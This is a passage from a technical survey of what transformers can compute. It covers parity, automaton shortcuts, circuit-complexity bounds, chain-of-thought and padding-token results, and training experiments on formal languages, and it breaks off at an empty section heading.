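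With a single layer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. The weight and value that another position contributes depend on its own bit and position, and on the last token, but not on any other bit. Each entry of a head's output is therefore a ratio of two sums, and every bit adds its own term to both. The remaining steps are a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, and their degree does not grow with $n$. By a theorem of Kane (2014), the sign of such a polynomial has an average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt{n}$, up to a power of $\log n$. One layer can reach this level by computing majority, which has an average sensitivity of about 8 for strings of 101 bits, but parity would require 101.

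The proof allows unlimited precision and any position vectors, and it doesn't rely on any conjecture about circuits. It does assume a fixed width, and its definition of a transformer leaves out layer normalisation. Together with the two-layer construction, it shows that two is the minimum number of layers needed to compute parity.

Two layers suffice only under particular assumptions, however. Chiang and Cholak's position vectors contain $i/n$, so they change with the length of the input. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed that dependence with a third layer. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, kept two layers but used hard attention and set $\epsilon$ to zero. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compare these designs with their own new one:

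| Construction | Layers | Attention | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | soft | position vectors that depend on input length; every position attends to the whole string |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | soft | every position attends to the whole string; no known limit on how fast position vectors grow |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard | layer normalisation with $\epsilon = 0$ |
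| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | soft | position vectors that grow polynomially |

The four-layer network needs no layer normalisation, and it also works when positions cannot attend to later ones, as in the decoders used as language models. It again finds parity by attending to the position whose number equals the count of ones. The method works only if the ones are a small enough fraction of the length, so the first layer splits the string into a fixed number of interleaved parts. For each part, the second layer computes a weighted average that encodes the count, and the third turns it into a much larger number that still encodes the count. The fourth uses that number to give the position matching the count the highest attention score, by a margin of order $n^6$. Nearly all the attention therefore goes to that position, and the head outputs $+1$ if it is even or $-1$ if it is odd. The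 feed-forward part then combines the parities of the parts.

This network assigns high probability to the correct answer on long strings, even without layer normalisation. Hahn's theorem doesn't apply because the attention scores grow with the length of the string.

### Shortcuts through automata

Parity is one of the simplest state-tracking problems, so solving it doesn't show whether transformers can solve harder ones. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied all problems with a fixed, finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. A transformer with $T$ layers could compute $T$ updates one by one. They call a solution a "shortcut" if its depth grows more slowly than $T$.

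Their first theorem is that every such automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with $\log T$. The network combines updates in pairs, like the circuit for the cups, and its width depends only on the number of states.

Their second theorem gives constant depth for automata whose groups are solvable. It relies on a result by Krohn and Rhodes (1965) that every such automaton can be built from two kinds of parts. One is a counter that wraps around, as in parity. An attention head computes the count by averaging, and the feed-forward network takes the remainder. The other is a memory cell that keeps its value until a new one replaces it, which a head can read by attending to the most recent write. The number of parts depends on the automaton but not on $T$. However, their bound on the width is doubly exponential in the number of states, and the counters need more units as $T$ grows unless the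 transformer may use a periodic function such as the sine. If the width can grow with $T$, even one layer can compute parity. This does not contradict the 2026 theorem, which fixes the width.

For automata that are not solvable, such as five cups, a constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width would require TC0 = NC1, by Barrington's theorem.

Some automata have better shortcuts than the general method provides. One example is a robot in a corridor of $m$ cells that receives "left" and "right" commands and stays put when it hits a wall. Subtracting the lefts from the rights can give the wrong cell, because blocked moves have no effect. But if the network can find the last time the robot was at a wall, it only needs to count from there. Liu and colleagues show that two layers are enough for a corridor of any length.

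They then trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the training data gave the correct state after every symbol. For every automaton, including five cups, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Problems in which order matters needed more layers, as the theory suggests. In a model trained on the corridor task, some heads attended to the most recent visit to a wall. But training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

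These models learned parity at length 100, where Chiang and Cholak's had failed. Liu and colleagues allowed more layers and, during training, supplied the parity of every prefix instead of a single answer per string. When few intermediate states were shown during training on the five-cup task, transformers could fail to find good solutions, while an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, remained accurate.

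The learned solutions were also brittle. Accuracy on parity fell when the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and errors clustered on counts that were rare in the training data. Random strings of 100 bits almost never contain more than 75 ones, so a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd has not been trained on a count of 80. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than 100. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but did not solve the problem, while the LSTM remained perfectly accurate. Liu and colleagues made transformers equally robust by training them to write out intermediate states with a bias towards recent tokens.

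### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

The logarithmic-depth construction by Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length. It also leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output in ordinary transformers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes both restrictions. For an input of length $n$, its network repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and finishes with nine more layers, using the same weights for every input length. It can run any finite automaton, so it can track the cups. The TC0 bound does not apply because the network's depth grows with input length.

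They also show that a network with enough padding tokens can check whether two points in a graph are connected. After round $\ell$, it has found all pairs joined by a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps. The next round doubles this distance by checking whether each pair has a midpoint within $2^\ell$ steps of both points.

With a fixed number of layers, both methods work for inputs up to some length. If the layers need not share weights, $d$ layers can track states over at least $2^{(d-9)/4}$ symbols and solve connectivity for at least $2^{(d-20)/2}$ points. Each added layer therefore raises the guaranteed number of symbols by about 19% and the guaranteed number of points by about 41%.

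| Layers | State tracking, guaranteed length | State tracking, fitted to trained models | Connectivity, guaranteed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 55 | none |
| 18 | 5 | 132 | none |
| 24 | 14 | 313 | 4 |
| 32 | 54 | not tested | 64 |
| 48 | about 860 | not tested | about 16,000 |
| 64 | about 13,800 | not tested | about 4.2 million |
| 80 | about 220,000 | not tested | about 1.1 billion |

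The paper's introduction gives lengths of 107 and 440,000 for state tracking with 32 and 80 layers, about twice what its formula guarantees.

The third column comes from their experiments. They trained ordinary transformers, without repeated blocks, on a version of the cup problem that uses only 60 of the 120 rearrangements and is just as hard in theory. For each depth $d$ from 6 to 24 layers, they took the best of several runs and recorded the last position $n$ at which accuracy was at least 95%. The results closely follow $d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$ ($r^2 = 0.93$). Doubling the length therefore required about 4.8 extra layers, compared with 4 in the proof, but the trained models handled much longer sequences than the proof guarantees at the same depth. Extra width helped far less, since doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven positions.

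These experiments show that training can find such solutions under favourable conditions. Training directly on long sequences did not work, so Merrill and Sabharwal started with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length in stages. They measured accuracy at lengths the models had trained on, so the figures don't measure length generalization.

### Existence, training and rounding

Chiang and Cholak conclude that whether a transformer can classify every string correctly, whether it can do so with low cross-entropy, and whether it can learn to do so are separate questions. Their plain parity network classifies every string correctly, but without low cross-entropy. Adding layer normalisation with $\epsilon = 0$ achieves low cross-entropy but doesn't make the task learnable. A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training has to reach them from a random starting point. Hahn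 and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, have since proved that transformers whose output depends on many input symbols occupy isolated points among all possible weights, a result that a later section explains.

Exact weights may also stop working once a computer rounds the numbers. Chiang and Cholak's network distinguishes neighbouring positions by a difference of $1/n$. In bfloat16, numbers between one half and 1 are $1/256$ apart. With more than 256 tokens, some neighbouring positions therefore get the same value of $i/n$, and the network cannot determine which of them matches the count. In float16 this happens above 2,048 tokens. The four-layer network avoids $i/n$, but its position vectors contain $i^{10}$, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000, while the largest number in float16 is 65,504. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider polynomial growth slow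 enough for inputs of practical length, but storing these values would require a number format with a much larger range than float16.

Liu and colleagues checked how rounding affects their shortcuts. The constructions still work if the precision of every number is proportional to $\log T$ bits, though some weights must then grow with $T$.

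## Proofs about chain of thought and other intermediate tokens

The limits on a single forward pass come from its fixed number of layers. A chain of thought gets round them because the model reads back what it writes. If $f$ is the function that a transformer computes from a text to its next token, generation appends one token at a time:

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

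The dot stands for appending. Within one pass, information only moves from each layer to the next. A generated token depends on the top layer of one pass and enters the bottom layer of the next, so after $t$ tokens a computation can have gone through about $tL$ layers in sequence. With six layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 6,000 layers instead of six. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, but many tasks need no more than that.

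### Parity and the cups, step by step

For parity, the model can write one token per input bit, giving the parity of the bits up to that point, with 1 for odd. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain as its basic example. For 1101, the chain is 1, 0, 0, 1. To write the last token, the model has to find the previous token, which is 0, and the fourth bit of the input, which is 1. They differ, so the new parity is 1. Each pass depends on only two tokens, however long the string is, and the feed-forward part needs a table with only four entries. Hahn's theorems don't rule this out, because they concern a single pass whose answer depends on every bit.

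For the cups, the model writes the row after each swap. In the earlier example, it writes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. If every possible row has its own token, each pass looks up the current row and the next swap in a table, which has 1,200 entries because there are 120 rows and 10 possible swaps. If the model writes the letters separately, it needs five tokens per row, and each pass copies one letter. The last swap in the example exchanges positions 2 and 4, so the model fills position 2 by copying D from position 4 of the previous row. With separate letters, a sequence of 1,024 swaps takes 5,120 tokens, but the number of layers stays the same. The circuit that combined rearrangements in pairs needed only ten rounds for the same sequence, but its depth grew with the length.

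Function composition works the same way. The model writes "Ruth", and the next pass can use that token to look up Ruth's father.

### What each number of tokens allows

In 2019 Pérez and colleagues proved the first theorem about intermediate tokens, showing that a transformer that generates them can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their design had a separate encoder and decoder, unusual position vectors and unlimited precision. In 2023 Feng and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one.

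Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then asked how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it may generate. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer solves with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ the set that a Turing machine solves in about $t(n)$ steps. They proved that

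$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. The upper bound on the right is the cost of running the transformer on a Turing machine. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so a text that ends up with 2,000 tokens takes about two million comparisons per head and layer. A further bound concerns memory. A machine can recalculate any vector when it needs it, so it only has to store the chain itself and about $\log n$ bits more.

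Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, measured the power of a chain by circuits instead. The main results, with the assumptions behind them, are:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformers can do | Attention | Precision | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | nothing outside AC0 | soft | fixed | Li and colleagues |
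| about $\log n$ | nothing outside TC0 | soft | grows with $\log n$ | Li and colleagues; Merrill and Sabharwal |
| about $n$ | run every finite automaton; nothing that takes much more than $n^2$ time | hard, shared between ties | grows with $\log n$ | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| any polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P | hard, shared between ties | grows with $\log n$ | Merrill and Sabharwal |
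| $T$ | evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates | soft | fixed, with width about $\log n$ | Li and colleagues |
| no limit | simulate any Turing machine | hard | unlimited | Pérez and colleagues |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a chain this short can solve only problems solvable with about $\log n$ bits of memory, and Kolaitis and Sengupta tightened the bound to TC0. A constant-depth circuit is enough because it can test every possible chain at once. For an input of 1,024 symbols and a chain of ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. The circuit checks whether every token in each chain is the one the transformer would have written at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and it ends with the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a chain this short would help.

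With about $n$ intermediate tokens, where $n$ is the input length, transformers can track the cups, which they can't do in one pass if TC0 differs from NC1. They still can't recognise every language defined by a context-free grammar (the kind that describes most programming languages) unless parsing can be done in roughly $n^2$ time, which is faster than any known method. About $n^2$ tokens are enough to decide whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another. A polynomial number of tokens is enough for every problem in P, including the systems of linear equations that one pass can't solve if TC0 differs from P. Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. For an input of 10,000 tokens, generating $n^2$ tokens would take 100 million passes.

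In the proof of the circuit result, each token of the chain records the value of one gate. Two bits differ if at least one of them is 1 but not both, and checking this takes four gates: an OR, an AND, a NOT and another AND. The parity of 1101 takes three such checks, so a chain of 12 tokens can evaluate the circuit. The position vectors specify which earlier tokens are the inputs of each gate. These vectors depend on the circuit, so each problem and each input length needs its own. The result is therefore weaker than a proof that a single setting of the weights works at every length.

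More tokens always allow more problems, provided the budget is at least $n$. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

For example, some problem is solvable with about $n^{1.01}$ tokens but not with about $n$. The theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits.

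Merrill and Sabharwal's inclusions already show, at a coarse scale, that transformers can solve more problems when they generate more tokens. If a transformer can solve a problem with $n$ tokens, a Turing machine can solve it in at most about $n^3$ steps. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be solved in $n^9$ steps but not in $n^3$. Transformers can therefore solve these problems with $n^9$ tokens but cannot solve them with $n$.

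To sharpen this, suppose that $n$ tokens were as good as $n^2$. Take any problem solvable with $m^3$ tokens on inputs of length $m$, and extend each input with blanks to length $N = m^{1.5}$. Since $m^3 = N^2$, the assumption implies that about $N$ tokens are enough for the extended input. A transformer could write the blanks itself and then solve the problem, using about $2m^{1.5}$ tokens in total. This is within a budget of order $m^2$, so by the assumption about $m$ tokens would be enough. Then $n$ tokens would be as good as $n^3$, and repeating the argument gives $n^5$ and then $n^9$, which contradicts the coarse version.

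Every positive result in this section shows that suitable weights exist. The proofs choose both the weights and the chain, so the transformer for parity writes only running parities. A trained model writes whatever chain its training has made likely, and it can make mistakes along the way. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time. The proofs do not establish whether training finds weights that keep such chains correct at new lengths, which a later section covers.

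### Rebuilding a tape from a list of steps

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned on one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head, writes a new symbol there, changes its state and moves the head left or right, according to a fixed table. A transformer can't change a token it has already written, so each token of the chain records one step (the new state, the symbol written and the move), and the transformer computes the tape's current contents from this record.

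Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this in three steps. The transformer adds up the moves to find the current cell, looks for the last time the head was on that cell, and reads off the symbol written then. Suppose the tape starts with 1, 1, 0 in cells 0, 1 and 2:

| Step | Cell | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | y | left |
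| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | left |
| 5 | 0 | x | | |

Before step 5, the moves are $+1, +1, -1, -1$, which add up to 0, so the head is on cell 0. The head was last there at step 1, when it wrote an x, so the machine now reads x instead of the original 1. If the head had not been there before, the transformer would take the symbol from the input.

The difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums. After $i$ moves, an average gives the current cell number divided by $i$, so the same cell looks different at different times. Cell 1 appears as 1 after one move and as 1/3 after three. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the factor $1/i$ with layer normalisation. They put the average and $1/i$ into a vector of the form $(x, y, -x, -y)$ and rescale it to length 1. The result depends only on the cell number $q$:

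$$\phi_q = \frac{(q,\, 1,\, -q,\, -1)}{\sqrt{2q^2 + 2}}, \qquad \phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

The product on the right is 1 if $q = k$ and smaller otherwise, so a head that attends to the highest score finds a step on the correct cell. For cells 1 and 2 the product is 0.949, but for cells 100 and 101 it is only about 0.000000005 below 1. Numbers just below 1 in 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.00000006 apart, so a computer using that precision would treat cells 100 and 101 as the same.

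The construction also needs attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, positions that attend only to strictly earlier positions, and layer normalisation that can act on a selected part of a vector. Standard transformers have none of these features, but the upper bounds hold with or without them.

### Blank tokens

Padding tokens add positions but no forward passes, so a transformer with polynomially many of them can still be converted into a threshold circuit and remains in TC0.

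Blanks have nonetheless improved some trained models. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reviews these experiments. Goyal and colleagues pre-trained a model to use up to 50 pause tokens before answering, and it did better on common-sense and mathematics questions. Pfau and colleagues, who called them filler tokens, found gains on simple mathematical tasks, but only when the training data included explicit supervision for a parallelizable computation. But a model did worse when Lanham and colleagues replaced its chain of thought with dots at test time.

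London and Kanade study transformers with vectors whose width grows with $\log n$ and a number of blanks polynomial in $n$. They prove that these transformers can do exactly the tasks in AC0 if precision is fixed, and exactly those in TC0 if precision grows with $\log n$.

In the proof, each blank stands for either a gate or a wire in a circuit, and the position vectors describe how the gates and wires connect. Two transformer layers reproduce one layer of the circuit. In the first, each wire copies the value of the gate or input bit it comes from. In the second, each gate adds up the values on its wires, and the feed-forward part compares the sum with a threshold. For the parity of 1101, the four threshold tests described earlier give 1, 1, 1, 0. The last position adds these values with alternating signs and gets $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so the parity is odd. For a string of 300 bits, this circuit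 has 300 gates in its first layer and 90,000 wires leading into them, so the general construction needs far more blanks than input tokens.

At fixed precision, the blanks are provably necessary for some tasks. Without them, a circuit of size at most $n^k$, for some fixed $k$, can simulate the transformer, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. This argument allows different weights for each input length. If one simple procedure must produce the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade can only prove a gap for a fixed number of layers and a number of blanks that grows faster than any polynomial. At logarithmic precision they can't prove any gap, because too little is known about the minimum size of threshold circuits. The results also depend on the assumption that a sum that gets too large stays at the maximum value. If it wrapped around instead, the class of functions the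 transformers compute would no longer be AC0.

They also trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. With only the final answer as a training signal, it never did better than chance at any length, with or without blanks. They therefore added "hints", which are extra labels for intermediate results:

| Setup | Hints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| each position sees only earlier ones, no blanks | parity of the bits so far | chance by 100 bits |
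| each position sees the whole string, no blanks | whether there are at least 1, 2, 3, … ones | near perfect up to about 200 bits |
| each position sees only earlier ones, $n$ blanks | whether there are at least 1, 2, 3, … ones | better than either of the others |

London and Kanade attribute part of the gain to the blanks' position after the input. Every blank sees the whole string, whereas in a decoder without blanks only the last position does. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer parity network similarly needs each position to average over the whole string. However, the first and third rows differ in their hints as well as their blanks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the blanks. The labels on the blanks also spell out the first layer of the threshold circuit, so the experiment shows that training can learn a circuit when given that layer, but not that it would discover one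 unaided.

Amiri and colleagues prove that no polynomial number of blanks is enough to compute parity, which appears to contradict London and Kanade's result for TC0. The two results assume different kinds of attention. Amiri and colleagues assume hard attention, where each head attends to a single position, and this keeps a transformer inside AC0 even with polynomially many blanks. London and Kanade's result relies on heads that average. An exponential number of blanks would be enough even under hard attention, because each blank could check for one string of odd parity. In Amiri and colleagues' training runs, blanks did not help models learn parity at longer lengths.

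### Repeating layers instead of writing tokens

A model can also gain sequential steps without writing anything by looping, which means running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's logarithmic-depth network for automata uses looping. Their method for graph connectivity combines looping with padding, because the blank tokens provide room to store every pair of points.

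Zhou and Lu (2026) prove in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that loops can take over part of a chain of thought. Each repeat of the block carries out one step of a simulated machine, and the model writes a token only once every $R$ steps. In the cups example with $R = 3$, the model would write the row after the third, sixth and ninth swaps and keep the rows in between in its internal vectors. A chain of 3,000 tokens would shrink to 1,000. The window of text that the model must attend to also shrinks by a factor of $R$, up to a limit that depends on how much memory the simulated machine uses.

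The block still runs 3,000 times, so the total work doesn't shrink. The number of stored vectors doesn't shrink either. The theorem also assumes that the stored vectors already contain the input in a suitable form, and it doesn't count the work of putting it there. Still, it implies that the length of a visible chain need not reflect how many sequential steps a model takes. Zhou and Lu conjecture that a large $R$ would make the computation hard to learn, because ordinary next-token training provides no signal for steps the model doesn't write down.

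### How short a chain can be

The constructions show that certain chains are long enough, and Amiri and colleagues ask how short a chain can be for transformers in which each head attends to one position. They start from a version of Hahn's argument, in which an adversary fixes a small share of the input bits so that every vector depends on at most $c$ others. Each token of the chain then depends on few input bits, so the adversary can fix those as well. Fixing a chain of $g$ tokens takes at most $cHLg$ further bits, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $L$ is the number of layers. If $g$ grows more slowly than the input length $n$, these bits are a vanishing share of the input, so the adversary can fix the whole chain and the answer while leaving most of the input free.

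As in Hahn's proof, that can't happen with a correct transformer for parity, so the chain must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Similar arguments apply to other tasks:

| Task | Shortest possible chain, up to a constant factor | Chain known to work |
|---|---|---|
| parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| multiplying two $N$-digit binary numbers | $N$ | $N \log N$ |
| median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
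| reachability in a graph with $E$ edges and $V$ points | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$ |

The chain for multiplication uses the Fourier transform, so its length grows as $N \log N$ rather than $N^2$, as in school multiplication. For numbers of 1,000 digits, $N^2$ is a million and $N \log_2 N$ is about 10,000. For finite automata, a hard-attention transformer needs no chain if the task is in AC0. Otherwise, the chain's length must be linear in the length of the input.

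These bounds don't depend on any conjecture, but their strength depends on the constant factor. With $c = 10$, eight heads and six layers, each token of the chain would let the adversary fix up to 480 input bits, so the argument would not rule out a chain with one token for every 500 bits or so. The constants in Hahn's original proof are far larger, and with them the bound would rule out nothing for any input of practical length. The bounds also cover only hard attention. The hand-built networks of the previous section use soft attention and compute parity with no chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of transformer could solve these tasks with short chains that are also learnable.

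In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, training transformers with chains that contained only every $k$-th running parity worked up to about $k = 3$. The theorem would allow any fixed $k$, so this limit comes from training or from the size of the model. On multiplication of numbers with up to 16 binary digits, small transformers succeeded at all lengths with the $N \log N$ chain but failed to generalise without a chain.

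### Soft attention, ordinary precision and summaries

Most of the Turing machine constructions depend on hard attention or on precision that grows with the input. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, look for a construction closer to the models that people train. They also compare earlier ones, including a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that uses soft attention and a single setting of the weights but needs an exponentially long chain. For a machine that runs for $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells, the requirements grow as follows:

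| Construction | Layers | Width | Bits per number | Tokens generated | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | fixed | $\log t$ | $t$ | hard |
| Li and colleagues | fixed | $\log t$ | fixed | $t \log t$ | soft |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | fixed | $t$ | exponential in $t$ | soft |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | $\log t$ | $\log t$ | $\log \log t$ | $t$ | soft |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | $\log s$ | $\log s$ | $\log \log s$ | $t$ | soft |

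Brösamle and Eckstein avoid fractions such as $1/i$ by storing only the values $-1$, 0 and 1. They write positions in binary, with one vector entry per bit. To find the last time the machine's head was on a given cell, the transformer does a binary search over the earlier tokens, and each layer determines one more bit of the answer. With a context of about a million tokens, the search takes 20 layers. The best match always scores clearly higher than the others, so soft attention can select it without enormous weights, and extra feed-forward layers correct slightly wrong values to $-1$, 0 or 1. According to their calculation, bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. However, the model has to grow, though slowly, with the length of the chain, so no single set of weights works for every input.

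In a summarised chain of thought, the model periodically writes down everything it still needs and continues from that summary alone. For the cups, the summary would contain the current row and the swaps still to come. The amount of text the model has to attend to then depends on how much memory the task takes rather than the number of steps. The proof has to specify when the model summarises, because summarising too often would use most of its tokens on summaries, and summarising too rarely would make the text between them too long. Brösamle and Eckstein make the length of each segment proportional to the length of the summary it starts from, which keeps the total number of tokens proportional to $t$ plus the length of the input.

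To test the idea, small transformers were trained to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. Six-layer models performed well with summaries. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on puzzles that needed much shorter chains. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This result fits a theory in which a longer context requires a larger model more than higher precision, though the evidence comes from one task.

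A 12-layer model with summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each. It was trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens without summaries. The search needs the same amount of memory for every puzzle, so the segments did not get longer as the puzzles got harder. Brösamle and Eckstein don't claim that training will generally find the weights in their proofs. Their construction can also run finite automata without a chain of thought, but they note that training achieves less there than the construction allows, because transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

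## Training experiments on parity, state tracking and composition

In a training experiment, researchers test whether a particular training recipe produces weights that do a task. They choose a design, generate examples, train networks from several random starting points and count the errors on new inputs. If every run fails, the result applies only to that combination of model size, position vectors, examples and optimiser settings, and a different recipe may still succeed. Most of the well-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used very small models. Later recipes have done better on parity.

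### Parity and other formal languages

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained transformers on 27 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The networks had at most four layers and vectors of at most 32 numbers, and the training set held 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 bits. After each symbol, the network had to predict which symbols could legally come next. In the parity language, 0 and 1 are always legal, but the string may end only if it has an even number of ones so far, so the network had to work out the running parity at every position.

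The best transformers got 68.7% of new strings right at lengths of 2 to 50 bits and 0.0% at 52 to 100 bits, while LSTMs got 100% at both. A string counted as right only if the network was right at every position, which makes the drop look steeper. A network with an independent 90% chance of being right at each position would get only about one 76-bit string in 3,000 entirely right. The 0.0% is clear evidence that these transformers did not generalise to longer strings, but they may have done better than guessing at individual positions.

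The same small transformers did well on some tasks that involve counting. One language has two types of bracket, and each type must balance on its own, though the two may overlap, as in ([)]. Without position vectors, transformers trained on up to 50 symbols scored 100% on strings of 51 to 100 symbols and 93.0% on strings of 101 to 150. With ordinary absolute position vectors, they scored 63.3% on the longer set. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the attention outputs in a trained network had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of unclosed brackets divided by the length of the string, which is the ratio their hand-built solution computes.

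However, removing the position vectors makes parity impossible. Without them, every position in a string of ones starts with the same vector. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so the positions remain identical through every layer. The network must therefore give the same output after 11 as after 111, although only 11 has even parity. This proof covers networks of any size and needs only very short strings. It assumes that the string has no start marker. A marker's share of the attention would shrink as the string grew, so the positions would no longer be identical.

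Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on strings made up of an even number of a's and no other symbols. The training strings had lengths up to 500, and the test strings had lengths from 502 to 600. The networks had no residual connections, so that they could not memorise the position vectors. Networks with standard position vectors scored 0%, while those with a position signal that alternates between 1 and −1 scored 100%. Networks with the alternating signal scored 0% when the number of a's had to be a multiple of four, because the signal repeats every two positions.

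One of their experiments showed a failure that had been predicted from a proof. The language contains ordinary brackets and a reset symbol #, which cancels everything before it. In `[ [ # [ ]`, all brackets since the reset have been closed, so the string may end. In `# [ [ [ ]`, two are still open, so it may not. Both strings contain the same symbols and end with the same one, so a single layer without position vectors computes the same average for both and gives the same answer. Trained networks with one layer got 38.9% of longer strings right, and those with two layers got 99.2%.

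Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, ran a much larger study, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs. At the lowest level, a fixed amount is enough. The next level requires a stack, where only the top item is accessible, and the one above it requires a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere. The transformers had five layers and vectors of 64 numbers. They trained for a million steps on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and then faced inputs of 41 to 500. For each task, Delétang and colleagues reported the best result from ten random seeds, three learning rates and five kinds of position encoding. The figures below, for eight of the tasks, give the percentage of output symbols that were correct:

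| Task | Memory needed | Transformer | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity | fixed | 52.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| are the first and last symbols equal? | fixed | 96.4 | 100.0 | 50 |
| arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | fixed | 24.2 | 100.0 | 20 |
| reversing a string | stack | 62.3 | 60.9 | 50 |
| arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | stack | 32.5 | 59.2 | 20 |
| writing a string twice | tape | 52.8 | 57.6 | 50 |
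| adding two binary numbers | tape | 54.3 | 55.5 | 50 |
| sorting a string of digits from 0 to 4 | tape | 91.9 | 99.3 | 20 |

The hierarchy predicts the transformer's results badly. The transformer failed at parity, which is on the lowest level, and succeeded at sorting, which is on the highest level tested. The hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require, whereas the circuit classes rank them by the number of sequential steps. The five-cup problem is on the lowest level of the hierarchy because a machine only has to remember which of 120 arrangements the cups are in, yet it is complete for NC1. Sorting, despite its higher level in the hierarchy, is in TC0.

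Circuit classes don't explain most of the failures either, because parity, addition, reversal and copying are all in TC0. But evaluating arithmetic with brackets is outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ, because such arithmetic can express any Boolean formula. If $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, then $x \cdot y$ is AND and $1 - x$ is NOT.

Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail on longer inputs because the position encodings take on unfamiliar values. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activations for inputs of length 50 resembled those for length 40, but at length 150 they looked completely different. They also suggest that their results might imply hard limits on what larger models and more data can achieve. That goes further than their caveat allows. They say that when an architecture fails a task, they cannot guarantee that no weights would solve it, only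 that their training did not find any.

The later experiments described in the previous two sections support the caveat, because transformers learned parity when training gave them intermediate results as well as the final answer.

Some reported failures on "parity" come from a task in which the network must also work out which bits to count. Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, trained transformers to infer a rule from labelled examples in the prompt. When the rule was the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits, accuracy was close to random. Finding the subset amounts to solving a system of linear equations over bits, so a network could compute the parity of a given string perfectly and still fail at this task.

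### Remembering one bit

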